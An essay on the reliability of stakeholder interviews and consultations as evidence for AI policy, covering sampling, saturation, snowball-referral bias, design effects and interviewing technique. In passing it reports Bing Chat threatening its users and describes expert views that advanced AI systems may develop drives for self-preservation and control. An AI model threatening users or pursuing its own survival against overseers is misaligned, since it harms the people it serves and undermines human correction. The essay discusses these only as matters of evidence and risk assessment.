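# How reliable stakeholder interviews and consultations are as evidence for AI policy

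## What interviews and consultations can be evidence of

People who make or try to influence AI policy learn much of what they know by asking others, mainly through elite interviews and consultations. In an elite interview, a researcher questions someone whose position gives them knowledge of decisions or influence over them, such as a laboratory executive or a security official. Political scientists have long interviewed legislators and their staff this way. *Elite Interviewing*, a guide for students by Evans, uses "elites" to mean people who make their living at politics or play a leading part in it, but work on AI also uses the word for company staff and technical experts. In a consultation, a government asks for views on a policy question and collects the answers in writing or at meetings. Some consultations are open to anyone, while others are limited to people officials choose.

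In March 2024, Gladstone AI published a report commissioned by the US State Department. It warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", and TIME quoted its call for the government to move "quickly and decisively". According to Egan's CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, the findings rested on interviews with more than 200 people over more than a year, including executives of leading AI companies, cybersecurity researchers, weapons experts and national security officials. This raises the question of what such interviews can prove about a threat of extinction.

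Gladstone's interviews could prove some things about the laboratories. According to Claims Journal (2024), one of the report's two main concerns was weak security, which might let a rival steal an advanced system. Laboratory staff are about the best witnesses available on that subject. The other concern was that the laboratories might lose control of the systems they were building. Nobody Gladstone interviewed could have watched that happen with a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, so on this point even the best-placed executive was offering a forecast. Gladstone also proposed an action plan, which adds the claim that these particular measures would reduce the danger. The figure of 200 is only the number of people Gladstone talked to, and it doesn't show how many of them agreed or how many other people would have.

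### The main forms of consultation

US agencies make most of their binding rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments for a set period (often 30 to 60 days), and then publishes the final rule with an explanation that responds to significant objections. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down. A single well-documented comment can therefore do more to change a rule than ten thousand identical complaints.

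A US agency can issue a request for information (RFI) to collect written comments before it has proposed any rule. The White House science office used one in February 2025 to gather ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Because an RFI contains no draft to criticise, respondents largely choose their own subjects. One company may write about export controls and another about copyright, so a reader can't tell whether they agree on either.

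British government departments often consult by publishing a paper with a fixed list of options. The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024, had four, including leaving the law alone and letting developers train on protected works unless the owners object. Officials can easily count the answers, but the counts depend on which options were listed. Someone who wants a fifth arrangement has to pick the nearest option or explain the idea in free text.

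The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), a handbook for its staff, describes two ways to gather public views. A "call for evidence" is a three- or four-page document that explains how the Commission understands a problem and what it might do, and anyone can send feedback for four weeks. The Commission may also run a public consultation, normally for twelve weeks, using a questionnaire with questions for citizens and often more specialised ones for experts. Officials then publish the contributions, a short factual summary, and eventually a "synopsis report" on how far they took the views into account.

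Officials also hold invited roundtables with companies, academics and campaigners. These resemble group interviews because officials can ask follow-up questions. But participants speak in front of one another, so a start-up may not want to contradict the cloud provider it depends on.

### Five kinds of claim

The easiest thing to learn from testimony is a party's position. A company that files a consultation response under its own name has stated its position, so confirming it doesn't require a sample or a statistical test. The company may still be privately willing to accept less than it asks for, or may lobby hardest on a point that takes up one line of its response. An interview can sometimes reveal this, provided the interviewer knows whether the interviewee is speaking for the company.

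Interviews matter most for learning how someone made a decision. Evans gives the example of committee assignments in the US House of Representatives. Members' requests are not generally available to researchers, so scholars ask members or their staff what the members wanted and why. A researcher studying AI policy who wants to know why a laboratory delayed a model, or why a ministry dropped an option, is in the same position. Political scientists use the term process tracing for reconstructing, step by step, how causes led to an outcome in a particular case. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, value interviews for this work because they help researchers learn how the people involved dealt with one another and understood their own actions. Random sampling is little help here, because if four people made the decision, a random sample of the ministry's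 staff will probably miss all four. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues for choosing interviewees by other means.

Interviews with whoever is willing to talk can't establish how common a view or practice is. Suppose twelve engineers at different companies each describe a skipped safety test. Their accounts, if true, show that some companies skip tests, but not whether 5% or 60% do. To estimate that share, a researcher needs a list of the companies and a sample that doesn't depend on who was willing to talk.

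When witnesses talk about the future, it helps to separate their own plans from their other predictions. A chief executive knows how many data centres the company intends to build. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive also involves predicting what rivals and investors will do and how algorithms will improve, and the chief executive has inside knowledge of only some of that.

Claims about what effect a policy would have are the hardest to support with interviews and consultations. A respondent who writes that a licensing rule would halve investment is predicting investment both with and without the rule. The respondent may also be the only one with the financial records needed to estimate the rule's cost, and may have a reason to overstate it. Testimony is still useful for identifying how a policy would have its effects. For example, a small developer may notice that a reporting deadline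 is impossible to meet, which the officials who drafted it had missed. Estimating the size of the effect requires other evidence, such as data from places that have already tried the rule.

| Claim | What an interview can establish | What a consultation response can establish |
|---|---|---|
| What a party's position is | The position, and sometimes private reservations | The position on the record |
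| How a decision was made | A participant's account, which the researcher can check against others | Usually little, as most respondents were outside the room |
| How common a view or practice is | That it exists, and what varieties it takes | That it exists, and its share among those who answered |
| What will happen | The witness's own plans; expectations and the reasons for them | Declared plans and expectations, often with a motive attached |
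| What effect a policy would have | Likely mechanisms and overlooked costs | The same, plus any data the respondent supplies for checking |

### Reliability and validity

In *Interview Research in Political Science*, Mosley (2013) evaluates interviews by their reliability and validity, two standards that apply to any method of measurement. An interview is reliable if repeating it would produce the same information, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

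Different interviewers can get different answers from the same person, which lowers reliability. Mosley cites a researcher who found it harder to interview pro-life activists than pro-choice ones because the pro-life activists often assumed that she disagreed with them. An AI executive might likewise be wary of a researcher from a campaign group and more relaxed with one from a trade association. But a changed answer doesn't always mean the interview was unreliable, because circumstances may have changed. Mosley interviewed professional investors in early 1997 and again in October 1998, after the Asian financial crisis and Russia's near-default, and found that their views had often changed. She made these changes part of her study. Interviews about AI also go out of date, probably faster.

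Validity often depends on vocabulary. The phrase "government partisanship" meant little to the investors Mosley interviewed, though they had plenty to say about a left-leaning government or the Labour Party. The word "safety" is likely to cause problems in AI interviews. An engineer may take it to mean filtering offensive output, while an official may think of a system escaping human control, so they can appear to agree in the transcripts when they actually disagree.

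Questionnaires have this problem too. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) criticised the European Commission's consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act for giving only respondents who wanted more regulation options to explain their answers. If the complaint is fair, a summary of the reasons people gave would cover only one side, whatever respondents thought. Repeating the questionnaire would produce the same lopsided result, so the consultation could be reliable but still invalid.

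### Who the answers describe

The target population is the whole group a finding is meant to describe. "AI experts are worried" might refer to everyone who publishes on machine learning, to the staff of five companies, or to the people a consultant happened to know. Those groups could easily give different answers, so a reader can't check the claim without knowing which one the author means.

People decide for themselves whether to take part (self-selection), so even with a clear target population, those who answer may differ from those who don't. The Commission tells staff in its toolbox that responses to a public consultation don't come from a representative sample, and that they should use a survey such as Eurobarometer if they need representative views.

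In early 2026 the European Commission asked the public how to improve its framework for impact assessments and consultations. It received 286 responses, and Markeviciute (2026) reported that a large majority wanted to keep those tools strong. This is to be expected, since people who respond to such a consultation probably already value these tools. Their arguments may be excellent, but the majority is very weak evidence of what Europeans in general think. In its summary of an earlier consultation on the same subject, the Commission had acknowledged a self-selection bias. Of the 40 position papers submitted to that consultation, 16 were duplicates or dealt with something else.

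Who gets interviewed depends on whom the researcher approaches and who agrees. In snowball sampling, it also depends on whom earlier interviewees recommend. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that conversations with friends at the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, had helped shape the authors' views before they won the contract. The friends may have been right, but a reader would want to know how many of the 200 came from the same circle.

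### Bias and random error

Random error is the variation in results that comes from which people happen to be asked. It raises the result as often as it lowers it, and it shrinks as the number of answers grows. Bias shifts the result in one direction, and collecting more answers in the same way does not remove it.

Suppose 30% of AI researchers hold some view, and those who hold it are three times as likely to answer a consultation as those who don't. The expected share of answers expressing that view is then (0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or about 56%. With 200 answers, random error adds roughly seven percentage points either way. With 20,000 answers it adds less than one point, but the expected share is still about 26 points too high.

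A reader can calculate how uneven turnout would have to be for a consultation to overstate support by a given amount. If 80% of respondents favour a measure but only 50% of the target population does, supporters must have been four times as likely to respond as opponents. That difference would be absurd in a mandatory census, but it is quite plausible when a few hundred people answer out of a population of some 450 million.

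Every method has biases, so researchers triangulate by testing a finding against sources whose errors are likely to differ. Investors told Mosley that they paid little attention to whether a rich democracy had a left-wing or right-wing government. She then looked at bond prices and found that left-leaning governments had borrowing costs much like everyone else's. Bond prices have their own faults, but they aren't distorted by an interviewee's wish to sound sensible to a political scientist. Three executives at one company, or a company and the trade association it funds, may share the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When sources disagree, Mosley warns against simply discarding the interview, because it may have captured the process better than the other data did.

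### Why AI policy leans on testimony

So Evans's advice to start with documents or statistics, and to use interviews where those run out, sounds right. In AI policy they run out early, because companies hold much of the technical knowledge and decide how much of it to release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot that in 2023 sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the causes. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting known dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might use the document in court. When nobody has recorded what happened, interviews with the people who were there may be the only source left.

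The other reason officials use interviews is that AI changes quickly, and they can arrange an interview within a week or so. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's assessment a month before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by the time the report came out in March 2024, OpenAI had also released GPT-4. A controlled study of how a system affects jobs or crime can take even longer, and people may be using a different system by the time it appears.

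A company that declines to publish something can also decide which of its staff may talk about it, so interviews only partly make up for what companies choose not to publish. If officials get most of their technical information from the companies they might regulate, those companies can also gain influence simply by supplying it, which scholars of regulation call information capture.

### How much evidence policy should wait for

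Researchers disagree about how far governments should hold off until they have better evidence. In 2024 Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that governments should adopt "highly committal" measures only when the risks concerned meet a high standard of evidence. They also called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology.

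Casper and colleagues wrote *Pitfalls* largely in reply. They accept that policy needs evidence, but they think the existing evidence is skewed because companies disclose selectively and researchers study what is easy to measure. Disasters without precedent also leave no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had nine successful launches before the one that killed its crew. They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for years responded to proposed regulation by asking for more proof. Finally, they object that the 2024 article didn't list company ties held by five of its seventeen authors. Several of the seventeen have since disclosed such ties in print.

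Casper and colleagues' main argument depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or document their risk assessments. They concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence, which may never appear if disclosure isn't required until there is proof.

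The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard to highly committal policy, which a duty to file reports hardly is, and the group has since urged governments to require more disclosure from major AI companies. The remaining dispute is partly about the downside of such a duty. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration threshold practically negligible, because it would only mean that some companies do paperwork regulators never meant them to do. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and someone who expects such duties to grow will consider the downside larger. They answer that any later rules would come about because the new information had persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

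If a dozen AI lab employees describe serious incidents that their companies never reported, a government has a decent reason to require incident reports, and those reports will soon show whether the employees' experiences were typical. The same interviews would be weak grounds for banning a class of models.

The European Commission faces a version of this problem in its own procedures. One question in its 2026 consultation was how to reconcile evidence-based policymaking with the need for urgent action, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Call for Evidence on the Communication on Better Regulation* (2026). More than 60 civil society organisations, trade unions and public interest groups have since objected that the Commission's planned criteria for urgency would make it too easy for officials to skip impact assessments and consultations. According to the EEB's *Commission reply on Better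 Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026), the Commission answered in August that it would strictly limit and document any exceptions, and that targeted consultations would complement public ones rather than replace them. The signatories welcomed the commitments but said the outcome would depend on the details of the revised guidelines.

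## Choosing whom to interview

The conclusions that a dozen interviews can support depend on how the researcher found the people. Aberbach and Rockman (2002), in *Conducting and Coding Elite Interviews*, wanted to generalise about the political attitudes of top US administrators and members of Congress, so they picked names at random. A list of members of Congress was readily available, but they had to compile the lists of administrators themselves, agency by agency. They included only agencies concerned mainly with domestic policy. Career civil servants were eligible only if they held the top career post in a unit and reported to a political appointee. They then drew names in proportion to the number of eligible executives in each agency.

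With lists like these, every eligible person has a known chance of selection, so a researcher can report that about 60% of top career officials hold a given view, with a valid margin of error.

Random selection works badly for process tracing. Suppose 40 officials worked on an AI bill and four of them settled its final form. If a researcher draws ten of the 40 at random, the sample has a 30% chance of missing all four and only about a 0.2% chance of including them all. Tansey therefore prefers purposive sampling, or choosing interviewees for what they know. The researcher can start with people whose positions involved them in the decision, then add people whom other participants describe as influential.

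Aberbach and Rockman write that in a case study the researcher selects people who can fill in pieces of a puzzle. Authors go wrong when they pick interviewees for their knowledge and then write that "most experts" hold a view. Forty well-chosen insiders may give an excellent account of how laboratories test their models, but if 30 of them also favour licensing, that mainly reflects whom the author chose to interview.

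Purposive sampling also depends on the researcher's first guess about who mattered. Someone who assumes that a laboratory's policy team delayed a model will interview the policy team, and may never hear that the delay came from a shortage of chips.

It is hard to sample AI experts at random because nobody has a list of them, and people disagree about who belongs on one. Survey researchers often sample from people who have published at major machine-learning conferences. This gives them a real list, but it leaves out most lawyers and officials, along with engineers whose employers don't let them publish.

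### Access and refusals

More than 90% of the career civil servants whom Aberbach and Rockman approached agreed to an interview, which Aberbach and Rockman attributed to how rarely political scientists study bureaucrats. Members of Congress were harder to get. Their response rate was in the high seventies in 1970–71, and in 1986–87 it was so low that Aberbach and Rockman used the congressional interviews only as illustrations. Few writers of policy reports would limit their use of interviews with members of Congress for that reason.

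To get interviews, they suggest writing first on the most prestigious letterhead available, then phoning, and calling again if the secretary says the official is too busy. They also insist on speaking only to the person they sampled. Accepting deputies changes the sample, because subordinates replace the busiest people.

Goldstein (2002) warned in *Getting in the Door* that refusals do the most damage when the people who refuse differ systematically from those who agree. The resulting error equals the share who refused multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Suppose a researcher approaches 60 people and 40 accept. If 70% of those 40 support a measure but only 40% of the other 20 do, the interviews overstate support by a third of 30 points, or 10 points. If the two groups think alike, the refusals only reduce precision.

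The researcher doesn't know what the 20 think, and in AI policy there are reasons to expect their views to differ from those of the people who were interviewed. A laboratory employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement has more to lose by talking than a campaigner, and a company in the middle of a lawsuit may tell all its staff to decline. Former employees are easier to reach, but some left because they disagreed with the company.

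If a researcher is reconstructing a decision about a bill and one of the four people who made it refuses an interview, ten extra interviews with junior staff don't replace that person's account. The researcher can look for documents or ask the other three about that person's part in the decision, and should tell readers whose account is missing.

### How many interviews are enough

Qualitative researchers usually stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. The sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories from interviews and observation, and many other kinds of researchers now use it. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) reviews studies of when saturation occurs. In one, Guest and other colleagues found 114 themes in 60 interviews with female sex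 workers in West Africa. The first six interviews contained 70% of the themes, and the first twelve contained 92%. Results like these explain why so many researchers are comfortable stopping after about a dozen interviews.

It takes few interviews to find common views. Suppose a share p of a large population holds a view and would mention it if asked. Each interview with a randomly chosen person misses the view with probability 1 − p, so n interviews all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a view that 55% of people hold, six interviews miss it less than 1% of the time.

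Rarer views take more interviews to find. If 5% of people hold a view, 30 interviews with people picked at random have a 21% chance of missing it, and getting that chance below 5% takes 59 interviews. A random sample of 200 people, roughly the number Gladstone interviewed, would still have a 13% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population. A single mention is also weak evidence, because the researcher can't tell a minority view from one person's eccentricity. Guest and colleagues cite a tool by Fugard and Potts for calculating how many interviews are needed to hear a view more than once. To have an 80% chance of hearing a view at least twice when 10% of people hold it, a researcher needs 29 interviews.

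In AI policy, only a few people may know an important fact. If two engineers out of a hundred saw a company skip a test, interviews with a dozen of the hundred will probably leave out both, even if the answers form a clear set of themes.

Researchers can find a range of views with fewer interviews if they choose each new interviewee for being likely to add something, rather than at random. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) used simulations to compare random selection with two other procedures, one in which every new source supplied at least one new piece of information and one in which it supplied as much as possible. Both reached saturation with far fewer sources, but they also produced fewer repetitions of each point, so the researcher had less to confirm it with. Real researchers can only guess who will add something new, so their advantage is presumably smaller.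 He also found that saturation depended more on how likely each idea was to come up in an interview than on how many ideas there were.

Guest and colleagues quote an old complaint that saturation is "evident mainly by declaration", meaning that an author writes that it occurred and the reader has no way to check. The usual measure divides the themes found so far by the total found in the whole study, which isn't much help because the result always reaches 100% by the last interview. Guest and colleagues instead count the themes in the first four to six interviews, then the new themes in each later run of two or three. If the new themes in a run come to 5% or less of the early total, or to none at all, the researcher can reasonably stop, and a reader can see the numbers.

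Other scholars doubt that saturation can be measured. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that, at least in the kind of analysis they practise, researchers create themes by interpreting what people tell them. Another researcher might divide the same transcripts into a different number of themes and reach saturation at a different point. On this view, deciding when to stop interviewing is a judgement that the researcher should defend openly. According to *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, loosely structured interviews and interviewees who know little about the subject may both call for larger samples. Elite interviews tend to be loosely structured, but the interviewees tend to know a lot, so it's hard to tell whether they need larger or smaller samples.

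The probability calculations above all assume random selection, but Guest and colleagues point out that most qualitative researchers don't select interviewees at random. A researcher may stop hearing anything new because no other views exist, or because the last several interviewees are friends who share the same views.

### Snowball sampling

Interviewees are often friends because the researcher found them through one another. In snowball sampling, the researcher starts with a few people, called seeds, and asks each of them to name others. The people they name form the first wave, the people named by the first wave form the second, and so on for a fixed number of waves. *Estimating Global Network Density from Snowball Samples* (2026) traces this procedure to Goodman (1961) and warns that treating the results like data from an ordinary sample can bias the conclusions. In the textbook version,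 everyone named joins the sample, but interviewers usually contact only some of the people named, and some of those decline.

Recruiting interviewees through referrals works well with elites, who are more likely to answer a colleague's introduction than a cold email. Insiders also know which adviser wrote a particular paragraph of a policy. Referral can be the best method available for reconstructing how a decision was made.

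Snowball sampling, in which interviewees refer the researcher to other people, works badly for estimating how common a view is, because people tend to know and recommend others like themselves (homophily). Suppose a population splits evenly into two camps and the researcher's first five interviewees all come from one of them. If each interviewee refers two new people and 80% of referrals stay in the same camp, the first round of referrals will add about eight people from that camp and two from the other.

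In the first wave, 80% of the ten people are expected to come from the seeds' camp. In the second wave the share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, because some referrals cross to the other camp and a few cross back. Each wave's share is 0.6 times as far from the true 50% as the one before. The share across all interviews improves more slowly because it still includes the early waves.

| Wave | People in the wave | Expected share from the seeds' camp | People so far | Expected share so far |
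|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 5 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 15 | 87% |
| 2 | 20 | 68% | 35 | 76% |
| 3 | 40 | 61% | 75 | 68% |
| 4 | 80 | 56% | 155 | 62% |

A researcher who stops after 35 interviews can expect 76% of interviewees to come from a camp that makes up half the population. After 75 interviews, the expected share is still 68%. These figures depend heavily on the proportion of referrals that stay inside the camp. If 70% do, the expected share after 35 interviews is 67%, and if 90% do, it is 87%.

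In the model, a researcher who stops after twelve interviews because no new themes are coming up will have interviewed the five seeds and seven of their referrals. The chance that none of the seven comes from the other camp is 0.8^7, or 21%, so about one researcher in five would finish without interviewing anyone from that half of the population. If the twelve were chosen at random, the chance of missing that half would be about 1 in 4,000.

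Epidemiologists have a well-developed version of snowball sampling, called respondent-driven sampling, for groups with no list of members, such as people who inject drugs. Researchers usually limit each participant to three recruits and pay people for taking part and for recruiting. They then give less weight to participants with many contacts, since more people could have recruited them. According to the theory in *Understanding recruitment*, any bias from the choice of seeds disappears after enough waves. The table supports this for the individual waves. But getting the fourth wave down to 56% took 155 interviews, and few people writing a policy report will do that many.

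### How much information a referral sample carries

Even if the seeds come from both camps, referral makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, because people in the same chain resemble one another. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. A sample of 500 with a design effect of 10 is about as precise as a simple random sample of 50.

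In the two-camp model, the correlation between two people's camps is 0.6 raised to the number of referral steps separating them. A seed and someone they referred have a correlation of 0.6, and two people referred by the same person have a correlation of 0.36. Summing these correlations over every pair in a tree of seven people (one seed, two referrals, four more referrals) gives a design effect of about 3.1 when the researcher picks the seeds at random. So 35 interviews from five such trees would estimate the sizes of the two camps about as precisely as 11 interviews with people chosen at random.

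The method can perform worse on real social networks. In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) tested it on 85 networks that other researchers had already mapped. One consisted of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, including sex workers, people who injected drugs, and their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American middle and high schools. Because Goel and Salganik knew every person's characteristics, they could compare each estimate with the true value. They simulated 10,000 samples on each network, starting each with ten seeds, letting each participant recruit up to three others, and stopping at 500 people.

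The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but not in individual samples. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, while none of the 91 earlier studies in one review had planned for more than 2.5. The usual 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but they contained it 52% of the time in Colorado Springs (the median) and 62% of the time in the schools. Goel and Salganik also tried an unweighted average, which is closer to what an author does when counting interviewees. Its overall error was similar in the schools and for most traits in Colorado Springs.

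At those design effects, 50 interviews would give about as much information as 5 to 8 random ones. If 30 of the 50 favour some measure, the 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points with random selection. With a design effect of 5.9, the margin is about 33 points, so the true figure could be between about 27% and 93%.

The average can be almost exactly right despite the 76% in the two-camp model because Goel and Salganik picked their seeds independently and at random, so samples that leaned one way balanced samples that leaned the other. If a researcher always starts with the same circle of friends, the samples all lean the same way and the average is biased.

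People many steps apart in a referral tree have little in common, which limits the design effect, but a tree that branches a lot fills up with people only a few steps apart. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (Rohe, 2015) shows that the outcome depends on the average number of referrals per person, m, and on λ, a measure of how strongly the network divides into groups. In the two-camp model, λ is the share of referrals that stay in the camp minus the share that leave, so 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If m is below 1/λ², the design effect settles at a fixed value as the sample grows, and above that threshold it keeps growing.

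For λ = 0.6 the threshold is about 2.8, so two referrals each are safe in this sense but three are not. If 90% of referrals stay inside the camp, the threshold falls to about 1.6, and even two referrals each are too many. In a large sample with two referrals each, ten times as many interviews would then give only about 4.4 times as much information. Rohe's analysis also explains why the intervals in the simulations were so narrow. The procedure that produced them assumed that each person recruited exactly one other, so it ignored the branching.

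Nobody has shown that these figures apply to policy elites. The people who shape AI policy in one country may number a few hundred, so a researcher who interviews 100 of them has covered much of the group, however they were found. Elite interviewees also don't refer researchers to others at random. A good interviewee can usually, if asked, name someone who would disagree.

Other differences suggest that referral samples may be less reliable than the simulations imply. The simulations started from random seeds and assumed that participants recruited at random among their contacts and that everyone they recruited took part. Real referral studies lack these conditions, and Goel and Salganik thought the method would probably do no better in the field. When they counted only friendships that both students had reported, the median design effect in the schools rose from 5.9 to 18.9. A policy adviser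 who offers an introduction is probably drawing on a similarly close, mutual tie. The "5 to 8" is therefore best taken as a warning about percentages from referral samples, and has less bearing on the explanations and leads that such interviews provide.

Refusals can also bias samples recruited through participants' contacts. Rocha, Thorson and colleagues (2015), in *Respondent-driven sampling bias induced by community structure and response rates*, simulated recruitment in artificial networks of 10,000 people. In a network without separate communities, recruitment reached nearly everyone when every contact agreed to take part and about 60% of people when 70% agreed. Below about 35%, it stopped almost at once. In networks with strongly separate communities, recruitment needed a response rate of about 50% to get going. Low response rates produced strong bias whether or not the network had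 communities.

### Do AI experts fall into camps?

The two-camp model matters more because AI experts don't mix freely and their views cluster. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Asked on a five-point scale whether catastrophic risks were overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. An interviewer whose first contacts were all safety researchers would get a very different picture from one who began in industry.

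The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is more than a strict split into two camps would suggest. Recruitment was also a problem, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, the one that supported the survey. The answers also predate much of the recent progress in AI, so the shares may have changed.

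Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to sort them into AI safety (loss of control, deceptive systems, existential risk) and AI ethics (bias, accountability, present harms). Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships joined people in the same category. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. The overall figure is higher than either, presumably because of how the calculation handles authors with papers of both kinds, who made up 51% of the network. It rose to 89.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 most connected authors, so a small group accounted for much of the co-authorship between the two fields.

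The 80% in the model falls between these percentages, which makes the model less arbitrary than it may have looked. But the percentages measure co-authorship rather than referrals, and a safety researcher who has never written a paper with an ethics researcher may still be able to recommend several to interview.

The two studies also don't show whether people who know one another hold the same beliefs. Field measured beliefs but not who knew whom, and Roytburg and Miller measured connections but not opinions. Rocha and colleagues distinguish homophily from clustering, in which people are connected because they share an office or a city, whatever they believe. Referral distorts a percentage when people who know one another also agree on the question, which seems likely for existential risk and much less likely for, say, whether a reporting deadline should be 15 or 30 days.

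A researcher who recruits carefully from both the safety and ethics camps may still miss a substantial group whose main worry is something else, because experts' worries are so varied. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which came second. If everyone had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

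### Making a referral sample less lopsided

The easiest remedy is to choose seeds from opposed camps. If three of the five seeds in the model come from one camp and two from the other, the expected share after 35 interviews drops from 76% to 55%. The researcher needs some idea of the camps beforehand, and public statements such as open letters and signed consultation responses can help with that. Jeremie Harris's friends at the leading laboratories were a sensible place for Gladstone to start, but adding a few people who thought the danger exaggerated would have made a better set of seeds.

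Before asking anyone for names, a researcher can also list people by the positions they held. For a bill, that might mean the officials who ran the impact assessment, the committee's advisers, and everyone whom ministers recorded meeting about it. For a company's decision, the list will have gaps, although technical reports sometimes name contributors. If nobody later recommends someone on the list, such as the official who ran the impact assessment, the researcher will notice and can ask why.

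Capping referrals also helps, because the sample has to move further from its seeds. If each interviewee in the model gives one referral instead of two, the 35 interviews extend over six waves after the seeds, and the expected share falls from 76% to 67%. Fewer branches also keep the design effect down, as Rohe's threshold implies. Capping takes longer, since the researcher must finish one interview before arranging the next, and a chain with one referral per person ends as soon as somebody refuses. To reduce that risk, a researcher can take two or three names and approach the second only if the first declines.

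The researcher should keep a log of everyone approached, recording the person's type of employer, who recommended them, and whether they agreed to an interview. Many published reports leave this out, although it takes up half a page and needn't name anyone. The log lets readers check whether most of the sample traces back to one initial contact, or whether campaigners accepted far more often than laboratory staff. Readers can also work out the most that refusals could have skewed the results. If a researcher approached 50 people, 30 agreed to talk and 24 of the 30 supported a measure, then support among the 50 lies between 48%, if everyone who refused was against it, and 88%, if they were all in favour.

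## Conducting the interview and judging the answers

People who agree to an interview can still mislead the researcher, often without meaning to. Solarino and Aguinis (2020), in *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, asked researchers who had recently published management studies what they had found hardest about interviewing elites. Of the 37 who gave usable answers, 78% named access, 30% named getting honest answers and 16% named the interviewee's bias. One respondent wrote that the interviewee always wants to get something across, perhaps because of "some axe to grind" or a wish for credit. The percentages show what researchers find difficult, which may differ from how often interviewees mislead them.

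### Where answers go wrong

Interviewees with a stake in a decision rarely need to lie to give a one-sided account. A policy director who opposes a licensing rule can describe its costs truthfully and never mention its benefits. Asking for the other side's best argument helps: "What is the strongest case for this rule, and which part of it do you accept?" If the reply is a caricature, the researcher at least knows to look for the benefits elsewhere. Solarino and Aguinis cite a variant from Berry (2002), who suggested asking why a critic, such as the Wall Street Journal, disagreed with the interviewee. This lets the interviewer press the point without seeming personally sceptical. In AI policy, the question might be: "Some academics think registering a model would cost you almost nothing. Why do they disagree with you?"

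Interviewees also exaggerate their own part in events. One of the researchers in the survey found that the most senior leaders put themselves at the centre of the story, while others remembered it differently. Asking "How influential were you?" encourages this. Answers are harder to inflate when the question is specific, such as who wrote the first draft of a clause, or what would have happened if the interviewee had been on holiday that week. After a failure, interviewees may instead understate their part.

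Executives may also give their employer's official position instead of their own opinion. According to Solarino and Aguinis, this is less of a problem with managers just below the top and with executives who have retired or left. Official wording can also leave out a lot. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which Anthropic showed to METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public wording was consistent with this, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller speedup. An interviewer who suspects that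 an answer is vague in this way can ask for a best guess, the highest and lowest figures the interviewee finds plausible, and who inside the company disagrees.

People misremember events even when they have no motive to distort them. People asked how their company generally decides on a release tend to describe how the procedure should work. If the interviewer asks about the last release instead, they have to recall actual people and dates, and can check some of them in a calendar. The last release may have been unusual, so it is better to ask about the last two or three.

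Hindsight is harder to deal with, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember the outcome as more predictable than it was. An engineer interviewed after an accident may sincerely recall doubts about the decision. The interviewer can ask what the engineer expected at the time, what other options the team was considering, and whether the engineer told anyone about the doubts. If so, there may be a dated message that records them.

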